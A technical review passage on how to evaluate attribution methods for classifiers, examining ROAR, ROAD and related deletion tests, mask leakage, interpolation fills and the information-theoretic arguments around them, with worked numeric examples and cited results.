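In the earlier example, two sensors always give the same reading. Their readings, a and b, both equal 1 in class 1 and 0 in class 0, and the classes are equally common. The original classifier reads only a, so a correct attribution ranks a first. The tester removes one input by setting it to 0.

| Input removed | Accuracy of the original classifier | Accuracy of a verification model |
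|---|---|---|
| a (correct ranking) | 50% | 100% |
| b (wrong ranking) | 100% | 100% |
| a or b, at random for each example | 75% | 100% |

When a is removed, the original classifier always predicts class 0 and is right half the time, while a verification model uses b instead. Input a therefore appears unimportant under ROAR, even though the original classifier depends on it entirely. ROAR also gives the correct and incorrect rankings the same result.

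Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the verification model is not the original classifier, and that steady accuracy may only mean that another input holds the same information. They suggest looking for a sharp fall in accuracy when the last copy of the information is removed. For algorithms that explicitly select some inputs and ignore the rest, they advise masking the ignored inputs before retraining. This would solve the example, because with b already masked, a verification model trained without a would score 50%. They did not think deep networks needed this precaution, but a deep network can also learn to use only one of two copies. The tester usually does not know which inputs the network ignores, since the attribution is meant to find that out.

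The problem also arises without exact copies. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) point out that models with nearly the same accuracy may rely on entirely different inputs. They measure one fixed model's reliance on an input by switching that input's values between examples and dividing the new expected error by the old. They then find the lowest and highest reliance among all models that predict about as well as a chosen reference model. In the example above, one perfect classifier depends entirely on input a and another does not use it. Retraining without that input can only produce a model that does not need it.

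The effect is partial when the copies are noisy. *TempShap* (2026), a study of forecasting models, used two equally noisy copies of the signal that drives the target. Removing one input at a time attributed to the pair only about half of their combined importance, because the remaining copy partly replaced the missing one.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, tried to solve the problem by computing new attributions after every round of retraining. They used this method, Recursive ROAR, on text classifiers, replacing removed words with a special mask symbol. If a film review contains both "great" and "liked", removing "great" leaves the opinion clear, and a retrained model will rely on "liked". The new attribution should then rank "liked" first, so it is removed in the next round. On one set of diabetes medical records, gradient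 attributions beat random removal only in the recursive version.

Recursive ROAR finds redundant inputs sooner, but it does not show which copy the original classifier reads. In the two-input example, removing a and then b gives accuracies of 100% and 50%. An attribution that wrongly starts with b gives the same accuracies, because the retrained model reads a and the next attribution ranks a first. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test measures how faithful an attribution method is for a type of network rather than for one trained model. The score depends heavily on that type. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Integrated Gradients scored 56.7% with the language model RoBERTa and −13.9% with an older recurrent network, where zero is no better than random.

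### The objection from the data processing inequality

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) argue in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR can give an attribution map a better score after changes that add no information about the classifier. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, a new quantity computed from a quantity A alone, possibly with independent randomness, cannot contain more information about anything else than A does.

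Let X be the image, A the attribution map, Ã a blurred copy of the map, and Z the trained classifier together with the attribution method. Then

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, here for a given image. The inequality holds because the blur uses only the map. The theorem concerns information about the classifier. It does not limit how much information about the class remains in the image after the tester removes the top-ranked pixels, which is what determines retrained accuracy. If blurring the map lowers that accuracy, ROAR gives a better score to a map that tells us no more about the classifier than before.

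Song and colleagues use a small example to prove that this can happen. Input u equals the class, and input v is an unrelated coin flip. Suppose the classifier relies on v. A faithful map ranks v first, and after v is removed, a verification model uses u to score 100%. A fixed map that always ranks u first contains no information about the classifier, but removing u lowers the verification model's score to 50%, which counts as a better result.

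A tester would rarely meet this exact case, because a classifier that uses only v predicts the class no better than chance. But the example proves that a good ROAR score is possible without any information about the classifier. Experiments would be needed to find out how often this happens with real images.

Song and colleagues applied two simple filters to attribution maps on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photographs of birds). One was a Gaussian blur, and the other was a maximum filter, which gave each pixel the highest score in the 3 by 3 square around it. They removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels and averaged five trials. Blurring the map lowered retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the maximum filter did so in 74. With ROAD, the variant that fills gaps by imputation, the counts were 78 and 76. Some of the differences were small, and the 81 comparisons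 are not independent because they reuse the same images and maps, but the direction was consistent.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing its own attribution maps improved their ROAR results enough to match those of two methods with naturally smooth maps.

These experiments do not show that blurring makes a map worse. The average of ten noisy thermometer readings contains no more information than the ten readings, but it is usually a better estimate of the temperature than any one of them. Similarly, blurring might remove noise from an attribution map and make its ranking better match what the classifier uses. The data processing inequality limits the information in the map, but a deletion test uses only the order of the scores, and processing can improve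 that order.

Comparing two random rankings avoids this difficulty. Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from CUB-200 images, without using the classifier to choose either. With half of the image removed, retrained accuracy was 70.99% for scattered pixels and 28.15% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 61.95% and 5.33%. A network can estimate scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a large rectangle can hide the whole bird.

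This casts doubt on the best results in the ROAR study. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the gradient method and Integrated Gradients removed pixels spread across the image. Yet they compared all of these methods with removing scattered random pixels. The lowest accuracy that SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad produced on Birdsnap with 90% removed was 5.20%, close to the 5.33% that a random rectangle produced on CUB-200. The datasets and training differ, so the two figures do not prove that shape explains the result. But a fair control for a method that removes compact regions would remove equally compact regions at random.

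Song and colleagues also found that, across attribution methods, accuracy after retraining correlated strongly with how scattered the removed pixels were. A linear fit explained 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. This correlation covers only a few methods, and the better methods might also happen to produce smoother maps. Still, together with the random rectangles, it makes a ROAR ranking hard to interpret without knowing the shapes of the gaps.

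### Keeping the top-ranked inputs

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., AAAI 2026) gives another explanation for ROAR's poor results. Inputs with negative scores count as evidence against the class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring inputs first, so strongly negative inputs stay in the image until the end, and a verification model can learn from them.

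Suppose a dataset has ten classes with 100 images each. Stripes appear in 90 zebra images, 30 tiger images and no others. They count as evidence for "zebra", so they get positive scores in zebra images and negative scores in tiger images. Removing the highest-scored pixels takes the stripes out of the zebra images but leaves them in the tiger images. The share of striped images that show tigers rises from 25% to 100%, so the verification model can identify those 30 tigers with certainty. Cai and colleagues call this the Sign issue.

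An input can get a negative score even if it supports the correct class. Most classifiers turn their raw class scores into probabilities that sum to one, so an input that raises one class's raw score a little and another's a lot lowers the probability of the first class. For example, raw scores of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 88%. If an input adds 1 to the first score and 3 to the second, both become 3 and the probability falls to 50%.

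Cai and colleagues' main remedy is to keep the top-ranked inputs, remove the rest and retrain, so that higher accuracy is better. This least-relevant-first test with a verification model is an established idea, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it alongside ROAR. Cai and colleagues add two versions that need less computation. One fine-tunes the original classifier on 20% of the training images instead of training a new network. The other fine-tunes only the final layer, on 10% of the images, and is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They also run a most-relevant-first version with final-layer tuning, ranking inputs by the absolute value of their scores.

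The longer version, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), gives the figures for each procedure. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy is better in the ROAR column, because ROAR keeps the lowest-scored tenth of the pixels, and higher is better in the other two.

| Ranking | Lowest tenth kept, full retraining (ROAR) | Highest tenth kept, full retraining | Highest tenth kept, final layer tuned |
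|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.34 | 63.34 | 19.12 |
| Gradient | 74.05 | 72.58 | 19.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 84.16 | 83.45 | 23.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 79.54 | 83.86 | 31.57 |

The lowest-scored pixels were far more useful to a verification model than random ones, as they should be if strongly negative scores mark informative pixels. For the gradient method and SmoothGrad, they were even slightly more useful than the highest-scored pixels. Beating random removal in the middle column is therefore weak evidence for a ranking, because the reversed ranking would have beaten it too. Part of the gain may also come from mask leakage, which makes an attribution method look worse in ROAR but better when the tester keeps the top-ranked inputs.

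On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues combined the two final-layer tests by measuring the area between their accuracy curves. A larger area means a clearer separation between important and unimportant inputs. For a ResNet-50, the gradient method scored 2.84, Integrated Gradients 21.50, and a version of Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy inputs 30.07. For Swin-T, a vision transformer, the averaged version scored 30.05, but ordinary Integrated Gradients scored only 3.31.

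Cai and colleagues judge their procedure partly by whether it ranks Integrated Gradients first, as they expect from theory. That is a questionable standard, because the test is meant to check such expectations. When Integrated Gradients failed on Swin-T, they looked for the cause in the attribution method rather than in the test. The tests also replaced removed pixels with the same reference that Integrated Gradients used, which may have given it an advantage.

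Independent evidence also suggests that the gradient method's low ROAR scores partly reflect poor attributions. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images with a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, in random order. Only the digit determined the class, but the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves. This result did not depend on removing anything or on retraining.

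### Does the revision answer the objection?

Negative scores cannot explain the effect of blurring. Song and colleagues mostly used squared attribution scores, which are never negative, and blurring still lowered accuracy after retraining in nearly every comparison. Cai and colleagues did not test blurred maps.

Keeping the top-ranked inputs may reverse the bias, because scattered pixels give a sketch of the whole picture while a compact region shows only one part of it. Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet results are consistent with this. When they kept the top-ranked tenth of the pixels and retrained, Integrated Gradients reached 70.38%, compared with 63.60% for random pixels and 63.25% for SmoothGrad-Squared. In ROAR, SmoothGrad-Squared had done far better than Integrated Gradients. Hooker and colleagues concluded that keeping pixels was a poor way to tell attribution methods apart. Cai and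 colleagues correctly reply that the comparison mixed signed and unsigned scores, but the shape of the kept region could produce the same reversal.

Full retraining does not solve the example with u and v either. The fixed map, which contains no information about the classifier, ranks u first, so a tester who keeps the top-ranked input keeps u, and the verification model scores 100%. With the faithful map, the tester keeps v, and the verification model scores 50%.

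Combining both removal orders helps with the random rankings. Shah and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar score, the accuracy of a network trained on only the top-ranked pixels minus that of one trained on only the bottom-ranked pixels. A completely random ranking scores zero on average. The same should hold for blurred random noise, because its highest and lowest scores form the same kinds of shapes, so compactness alone would not raise the score. But a fixed map of the image centre could still do well, since photographers tend to put the object there, even though such a map contains no information about the classifier.

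Tuning only the final layer keeps the test closer to the original classifier, because most of that classifier is preserved. In the two-copy example, suppose the earlier layers pass on a and discard b. If the tester removes a, no change to the final layer can recover the class, and accuracy falls to 50%. If the tester removes b, accuracy stays at 100%. The test therefore correctly identifies a as the input the classifier uses. However, if the earlier layers pass on both inputs and only the final layer ignores b, tuning that layer lets the model switch to b when a is removed, and the test again fails to show that the original classifier relies on a.

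Tuning only the final layer preserves more of the original classifier, but much of the distribution shift comes back. Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% after full retraining. Cai and colleagues measured 12.98% with only the final layer tuned. The two groups' set-ups were not identical, but the gap is large enough to show that accuracy suffers more from the unfamiliar look of the altered images when a tester preserves more of the original classifier.

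## How can the positions of removed inputs reveal the class, and does interpolation hide them?

A fully retrained verification model learns what the replacement values look like, and it can also learn where they are, which may reveal the class. Suppose every photograph shows one ball on a plain lawn, on the left in half of the photographs and on the right in the other half, and the classifier has to tell which. A perfect attribution method marks exactly the ball's pixels. The tester replaces those pixels with grey in every training and test image and trains a new model. The ball is gone from every image, but the new model can still score 100% by checking which side the grey patch is on.

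ROAR removes the top-ranked inputs and retrains the model. An accuracy of 100% is the worst result an attribution can get, and the perfect attribution gets it here with the grey fill. If the fill instead looks exactly like the lawn, both classes become pictures of an empty lawn, so the new model can only guess and its accuracy is 50%, the best possible result. The attribution and the removed pixels are the same in both tests. With the grey fill, the model identifies the class from the positions of the removed inputs, which is called mask leakage.

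*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes this left-right problem and adds an example for the opposite removal order. Suppose an attribution method ranks the top of the picture as least relevant for one class and the bottom as least relevant for the other, whatever the picture shows. Removing the least relevant inputs first then leaves a gap at the top for one class and at the bottom for the other. A verification model can score 100% from the gaps, which is the best possible result in this order. Mask leakage can therefore make a meaningless attribution look perfect, and it can also make a good one look useless when the most relevant inputs are removed first.

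The original classifier is less affected by this leak, because it never learned what a grey patch indicates. If it responds only to a white ball, it will probably give the same answer for both classes and be right half the time. But if it treats anything that stands out from the lawn as the ball, it will also get the right answer from the grey patch.

### Mutual information and the leak

Mutual information makes it possible to put a size on the leak. It builds on entropy, which measures uncertainty. For a class C whose values c have probabilities p(c), the entropy in bits is

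H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

Two equally likely classes have an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between the class and an image X is the average reduction in this uncertainty from seeing the image:

I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C | X),

where H(C | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. An image with a grey patch on one side carries 1 bit about the class in the left-right problem, and an empty lawn carries none.

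Rong and colleagues use mutual information as a stand-in for the accuracy of a verification model. For two equally common classes, the accuracy A of the best possible classifier lies between two bounds:

(1 + I) / 2 ≤ A ≤ h⁻¹(1 − I).

Here h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and h⁻¹ gives the probability, at least 50%, that has a given entropy. With half a bit of information, the best possible accuracy is between 75% and 89%. It is 75% if half of the images determine the class and the other half give no information about it, and 89% if the class can be predicted from every image with an 89% chance of being right. More information usually allows higher accuracy, but 0.4 bits spread evenly over the images allows about 85%, more than the 75% for half a bit in the uneven case. A trained network may also be less accurate than the best possible classifier.

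Let M be the mask and x′ the filled image. There are two ways to add up the information that the pair carries about the class, depending on which one comes first:

I(C; x′, M) = I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′)

I(C; x′, M) = I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M)

Both sums describe the same quantity, so setting them equal and rearranging gives the identity that Rong and colleagues use:

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

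With their names for the four terms, the identity is evaluation outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigator. The table gives the values in bits for the left-right problem.

| Term | Meaning | Grey fill | Lawn-like fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature information | What the filled image adds once the mask is known | 0 | 0 |
| Mask information | What the positions alone reveal about the class | 1 | 1 |
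| Mitigator | What the mask adds once the filled image is known | 0 | 1 |
| Evaluation outcome | What the filled image reveals about the class | 1 | 0 |

The mask reveals the class under both fills, and only the mitigator changes. With a grey fill, anyone who sees the filled image also knows the mask, so no uncertainty about the mask remains and H(M | x′) = 0. The mitigator cannot exceed this uncertainty, so it is also zero and nothing cancels the mask information. The same happens whenever the tester marks removed inputs with a value that does not otherwise occur.

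Ideally, the filled image would reveal nothing about the mask, but Rong and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually impossible. If both depend on the class, each reveals something about the other. They therefore propose a weaker requirement, minimally revealing imputation, under which the two share as little information as possible, and none beyond what the class explains.

The names of the terms can mislead when the kept pixels also reveal the class. Suppose each photograph has the word "left" or "right" printed in a corner, and the tester replaces only the ball with the lawn-like fill. A verification model can use the word to score 100%. In the identity, feature information is 0 because the mask determines the class, mask information is 1, and the mitigator is 0 because the printed word also determines the class. The whole result is counted as mask information, even though the model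 cannot see the mask. A tester who finds informative masks and high accuracy therefore still has to check whether a model could have located the gaps.

### Evidence from CIFAR-10

Rong and colleagues checked both conditions on CIFAR-10. They computed attributions for a ResNet-18 with about 85% accuracy, using eight methods: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each in plain, SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions.

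They then trained another ResNet-18 to predict the class from the masks alone, which showed which pixels each attribution method had selected but not their colours. With the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, this classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 10% for chance among ten classes. This was close to the accuracy on full photographs.

To test whether a model could recover the mask from a filled image, a small network with three convolutional layers was trained to label each pixel as original or filled. It made almost no errors when removed pixels were filled with the dataset mean. With that fill, the masks were therefore both informative about the class and recoverable from the image, as in the left-right problem with grey fill.

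These masks are informative because attributions tend to follow the object. If a method selects the pixels of a horse, removing them leaves a horse-shaped gap. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, point out that such removal can add shape information to the image.

Mask leakage could also explain why several attribution methods did worse than random removal in the ROAR study by Hooker and colleagues. A verification model can classify more accurately by using masks that follow the object, whereas random masks carry no information about the class. The higher accuracy makes the attribution method look worse than random removal. Scattered gaps and negatively scored inputs could produce the same result, and the three causes can't be separated using the ROAR figures alone.

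The outline of a gap can help a classifier even without retraining. Balasubramanian separated three effects of masking an object: the loss of its content, the new colour in its place, and the shape of the mask. The control was a "broken" mask, whose shape should reveal little about the class, so any drop in accuracy should come from the lost content and the new colour. Layer masking, which limits the influence of the removed region in every layer of the network, gave the lowest average accuracy with object-shaped masks but the highest with broken ones. If layer masking simply destroyed more of the image, its accuracy should have been low with both. The results suggest that with the other masking methods, classifiers got some of their correct answers from the object's silhouette.

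### How noisy linear interpolation works

To make the gaps harder to find, Rong and colleagues fill them with values computed from the surrounding pixels. The method relies on the similarity of neighbouring pixels. In CIFAR-10, the correlation between a pixel and its direct neighbour is 0.89, and for diagonal neighbours it is 0.82. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of the eight pixels around it:

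value = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) / 12

Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12, so the eight weights sum to one. Diagonal neighbours count half as much because they are two steps away on the pixel grid.

Suppose a grey-scale picture has a sharp vertical edge, with every pixel to the left at 0.9 and every pixel to the right at 0.2. The tester removes one pixel just left of the edge. Three direct neighbours are 0.9 and one is 0.2, so together they contribute 2.9 / 6 = 0.483. Two diagonal neighbours are 0.9 and two are 0.2, so together they contribute 2.2 / 12 = 0.183. The replacement is 0.67 instead of 0.9. If the pixel were further from the edge, all eight neighbours would be 0.9 and interpolation would restore it exactly.

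Now suppose the tester removes two pixels side by side, p just left of the edge and q just right of it. Each is a neighbour of the other, so neither value can be computed first. The known neighbours of p contribute 2.7 / 6 + 2.2 / 12 = 0.633, and those of q contribute 0.6 / 6 + 2.2 / 12 = 0.283. This leaves two equations:

p = 0.633 + q / 6

q = 0.283 + p / 6

Their solution is p = 0.7 and q = 0.4. The row of pixels across the edge changes from 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 to 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, so the sharp edge becomes gradual. A gap of a thousand connected pixels gives a thousand equations, but each involves at most nine pixels, so a computer can solve them quickly. The solution fills a large gap with a smooth blend of the colours around its rim.

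The last step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without it, every filled pixel would exactly equal the weighted average of its neighbours, and a verification model could learn to recognise filled pixels from this pattern.

Quantus, a library of tests for attributions, uses a much lower default noise of 0.01, as does a copy of the pytorch-grad-cam code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software. In that code the noise is an absolute amount, so its strength also depends on the scale of the inputs. Noise of 0.1 is a tenth of the range from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but a much smaller part of that range if the tester has first divided the values by their standard deviation. Two studies can therefore both use this method and still disguise the gaps to different degrees.

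### How well interpolation hides the gaps

Rong and colleagues' filled-pixel detector made far more errors when trained on interpolated images than when trained on images filled with the mean colour. But they chose the filled pixels at random for this check, whereas attributions often select compact regions. A single interpolated pixel is hard to notice among real ones, but a network could recognise a whole interpolated region because it has no texture apart from the added noise.

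In the left-right problem, how well interpolation hides the removed patch depends on the background, and no single noise level suits both a uniform lawn and a textured one. If the lawn is one uniform green, interpolation without noise restores it exactly and the verification model scores 50%. Adding noise makes the patch speckled, and accuracy can return to 100%. If the lawn has visible blades of grass, the interpolated patch may stand out because it lacks them.

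A detector that fails to find the gaps is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because a larger network might still find them. The detector also doesn't need to classify every pixel correctly, since a rough outline may be enough to recognise a horse. A stricter check would train the mask-only classifier on the positions that the detector marks in interpolated images. The detector should look only at small neighbourhoods, so that it can't pass on information from the rest of the image.

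The table shows how the choice of fill affects CIFAR-10 accuracy in each kind of test. The percentages are for the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients with half of the pixels removed.

| Pixels removed | Model tested | Mean fill | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant half | Verification model | 74.95 | 67.52 |
| Most relevant half | Original classifier | 14.67 | 45.63 |
| Least relevant half | Verification model | 81.34 | 81.31 |
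| Least relevant half | Original classifier | 57.59 | 80.97 |

With the most relevant half of the pixels removed, interpolation lowered the verification model's accuracy by about 7 points compared with masking, as expected if that model had been using the positions of the removed pixels. Interpolation raised the original classifier's accuracy by 31 points, because interpolated images look more like real photographs. It therefore makes the attribution look better in the test with retraining and worse in the test without it. With the least relevant half removed, the verification model was equally accurate under both fills, probably because the kept pixels already showed the object.

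Interpolation may not have fully hidden the class information in the positions of the removed pixels. With mean fill, the verification model's accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 75.7% whether the tester removed 10% of the pixels or 50%. Accuracy would stay this flat if the model used the outline of the removed region to infer the class. With interpolation, accuracy also changed little, from 69.7% to 67.5%. Either the model could still detect the removed regions, or the kept pixels themselves carried much of the class information.

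Negatively scored inputs may be one source of that information, but they cannot explain the whole pattern. Interpolation and mean fill leave the same pixels in place, so the 7-point difference must come from the fill.

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai and colleagues argue against changing the replacement value as a remedy. They say that if this value differs from the attribution method's own reference input, the test removes the context that gives the scores their meaning, which can bias the result. The objection is strong for Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the difference in output between the image and the reference. But if every attribution method needs its own reference as the replacement value, methods with different references can't be compared on the same test. Using the reference as the replacement value would also hide any errors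 the two share.

### Avoiding informative or visible masks

Another approach is to choose the removed positions without looking at the image. Hesse and colleagues divide each image into a fixed grid of patches, delete one patch at a time, and record how far the class score drops. They then check whether the patches with the highest total attribution also cause the largest drops. Every image goes through the same deletions, so the mask M is independent of the class C. Therefore H(M | C) = H(M), and the mask information, I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C), is zero even if the deleted patches are easy to see.

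In exchange for this guarantee, the test cannot evaluate the ranking of pixels within a patch. Because it deletes one patch at a time, it also misses evidence that appears twice. If a photograph shows the same road sign in two patches, deleting either one may change nothing. Hesse and colleagues note that cutting the image into segments that follow its contours would bring the leak back. They also fine-tune the classifier on images with missing patches, so their test does not measure the original classifier exactly.

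*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) describes the same leak in terms of mutual information and avoids visible gaps by adding the evidence to the images itself. A backdoor is a hidden response, trained into a classifier, that makes it predict a chosen class when an image contains a small added pattern called the trigger. To remove pixels from an image with a trigger, the tester copies in the same pixels from the clean version, so the replacement is real content that fits its surroundings perfectly. This works only for evidence that the tester has added, because an ordinary photograph of a horse has no matching version without the horse. For other inputs, *Hide&Seek* (2026) argues that a fill is undetectable if it follows the distribution of real values given the inputs kept.

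### Do the rankings agree?

Rong and colleagues' test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills the gaps by noisy linear interpolation and runs the original classifier on the result, without retraining. The analysis of mask leakage concerns models trained on filled images, so it does not by itself justify a test on the original classifier. Rong and colleagues rely on agreement between rankings to justify that test.

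They ranked the eight attribution methods at each share of pixels removed, and compared the rankings from different tests using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the average correlations for CIFAR-10.

| Rankings compared | Mean fill | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first, verification models | −0.01 | 0.61 |
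| Most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first, original classifier | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Verification models and original classifier, most-relevant-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Verification models and original classifier, least-relevant-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Mask leakage would explain why the two removal orders disagree so strongly with mean fill. An informative mask raises the verification model's accuracy in both orders, which counts against the attribution when the most relevant inputs are removed first and in its favour when the least relevant are removed first. Among the four versions of Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version did worst in the most-relevant-first test with mean fill and best in the least-relevant-first test. With interpolation, the four versions ranked the same in both tests, with SmoothGrad first. The mask-only classifier had also been most accurate on the SmoothGrad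 version's masks.

Agreement between verification models and the original classifier matters because retraining is slow. On one graphics card, evaluating Integrated Gradients with retraining took 3,903 seconds with mean fill (ROAR) and 4,686 seconds with interpolation. Without retraining, it took 18.0 seconds with mean fill and 33.3 seconds with interpolation (ROAD). Rong and colleagues conclude that testers can skip retraining if they interpolate.

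That conclusion holds only for rankings. In the earlier example, where the most relevant half of the pixels was removed and interpolated, the verification model still scored 22 points higher than the original classifier. A tester can't use the ROAD curve to measure how much class information remains in the altered images, even if ROAD ranks the attribution methods correctly.

The results were less consistent on the dish photographs of Food-101. Interpolation again increased agreement between the verification models and the original classifier, raising the correlation from 0.12 to 0.81 for most-relevant-first and from 0.02 to 0.81 for least-relevant-first. Agreement between the removal orders rose from −0.26 to 0.26 with retraining, but fell from 0.32 to −0.03 without retraining, as in ROAD. Rong and colleagues explain that the accuracy curves on this dataset often lie close together, so small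 differences can change the ranking.

*H-Sets* uses only the most-relevant-first version of ROAD, saying that both orders give the same results in the original study. The correlations of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on Food-101 do not support this. The orders did agree in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), which applied ROAD to nine attribution methods on satellite images of burn scars and got the same ranking from both. Its own method came first, with areas under the curve of 0.114 for most-relevant-first (lower is better) and 0.657 for least-relevant-first (higher is better), compared with 0.128 and 0.629 for the next best method. The paper describes ROAD as reducing some artefacts of removal, but not as eliminating every distribution shift.

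### What agreement does not prove

Two deletion tests can agree with each other because they share the same error. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, blurring attribution maps usually improved the results in both ROAR and ROAD. Interpolation cannot prevent this, because the blur changes which pixels are removed before any are filled in. Mask leakage alone does not explain the preference for compact gaps, because the preference also appeared with random rectangles, whose positions did not depend on the class. Interpolation may even strengthen the preference, because it restores scattered pixels well but cannot restore the middle of a large gap.

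Agreement between the removal orders is also a questionable goal. In tests on the original CIFAR-10 classifier, the two orders' rankings correlate at 0.81 when the most-relevant-first test uses mean fill and the least-relevant-first test uses interpolation, compared with 0.58 when both use interpolation. If agreement proved quality, testers should use a different fill for each order, which nobody recommends. Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement may be undesirable, since one attribution method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding relevant ones.

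Rong and colleagues also compare only eight attribution methods. They report standard deviations of about 0.01 for the correlations, but these describe the variation between repeated runs with the same eight methods. A different set of methods might give quite different correlations. A correlation between two rankings of eight items must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Averaging over several shares of removed pixels helps only a little, because the same eight methods appear each time.

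Comparing a test's ranking with a known correct order is a more direct check than asking whether tests agree with each other. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, accept that ROAR suffers from mask leakage, and they use this more direct check. They degrade an attribution method step by step with random changes, so they know in advance the order that a good test should recover. They found that a common deletion test on an unchanged classifier sometimes rated completely random attributions above ones that matched the known evidence. This check may have a weakness too, because random changes may also scatter the selected pixels. A test that gives compact regions higher scores might then recover the correct order only because the degraded versions are more scattered.

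A random control does not detect mask leakage either. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* deletes the same amount of content at random and says this serves the same purpose as ROAD's leakage check. But randomly chosen positions carry no information about the class, so the control cannot show whether the positions chosen by an attribution method do. The mask-only classifier tests this directly, and the filled-pixel detector tests whether a model could use that information.

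## When do interpolated values leak information themselves?

Replacement values can leak information about the class even when the tester hides the positions of the removed inputs. Some replacement values reconstruct the removed content from kept inputs that hold the same information. Others are calculated using the removed values themselves, so they can restore information that the kept inputs lack.

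### Values computed from the kept inputs

Let K be the kept values, M the mask and x′ the filled input. If the tester computes the replacement values from K and M alone, perhaps with some random noise, the data processing inequality limits what x′ can reveal about the class C:

I(C; x′) ≤ I(C; K, M)

Noisy linear interpolation of pixels meets this condition, so the filled image holds no more information about the class than the kept pixels and the mask together. But interpolation may put that information into a form the classifier can use. In the example with two identical sensors, the original classifier uses only a. Replacing a with zero lowers accuracy to 50%, but interpolating a from b keeps it at 100%, so the classifier appears not to need a.

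Interpolation can also spoil a test that retrains only the final layer. If the frozen earlier layers pass on a and discard b, the test works when a is replaced with zeros. Interpolation instead puts the value of b in a's position, so the frozen layers pass it on and accuracy returns to 100%.

Rebuilt content also makes the CIFAR-10 results of Rong and colleagues harder to interpret. The original classifier was far more accurate when removed pixels were interpolated than when they were replaced with the mean. A smaller distribution shift may explain this, but interpolation may also restore colours and outlines that the classifier relies on. The accuracy figures don't show how much each effect contributed.

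### Values computed from the removed inputs

A replacement value leaks in the strict sense if it reveals something about the class that the kept values and the mask do not:

I(C; x′ | K, M) > 0

Filling a gap with the mean of the whole sample can leak the class, because that mean includes the removed value. Suppose a recording has four readings. In class 0 they are all 0, and in class 1 the third reading is 4 and the others are 0. The tester always removes the third reading, so the gap's position and the kept readings are the same in both classes. But the mean of the whole recording is 0 in class 0 and 1 in class 1, so a verification model can reach 100% accuracy from the replacement value alone. Using the mean of the three kept readings avoids this leak, because that mean is 0 in both classes.

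In general, if the tester removes a share r of the readings, anyone who knows the mean m of the whole sample and the mean k of the kept readings can work out the mean of the removed ones:

(m − (1 − r)k) / r

In the example, this is (1 − 0.75 × 0) / 0.25 = 4. A mean over the whole training set avoids the problem because it is the same for every sample. Geiger and colleagues tried replacing removed values with the mean of each medical image. This strictly leaks information, but a single average over a large image may reveal little about the disease. Blurring leaks much more because every blurred pixel is a separate weighted average that includes removed pixels.

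Some interpolation rules also use removed values. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, compare replacement methods on images, sound and EEG, which records electrical activity of the brain through sensors on the scalp. Their interpolation follows a different rule for each kind of input:

- Pixels, EEG channels and the cells of a spectrogram (a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment) get a weighted average of kept neighbours plus noise, as in ROAD.
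- A removed stretch of time gets a random, jagged curve that passes through three anchor points. These are the original readings at the beginning, middle and end of the removed stretch.
- A removed band of EEG frequencies gets new strengths from a smooth curve fitted to the other frequencies, but each wave keeps its original phase, which is the timing of its peaks and troughs.

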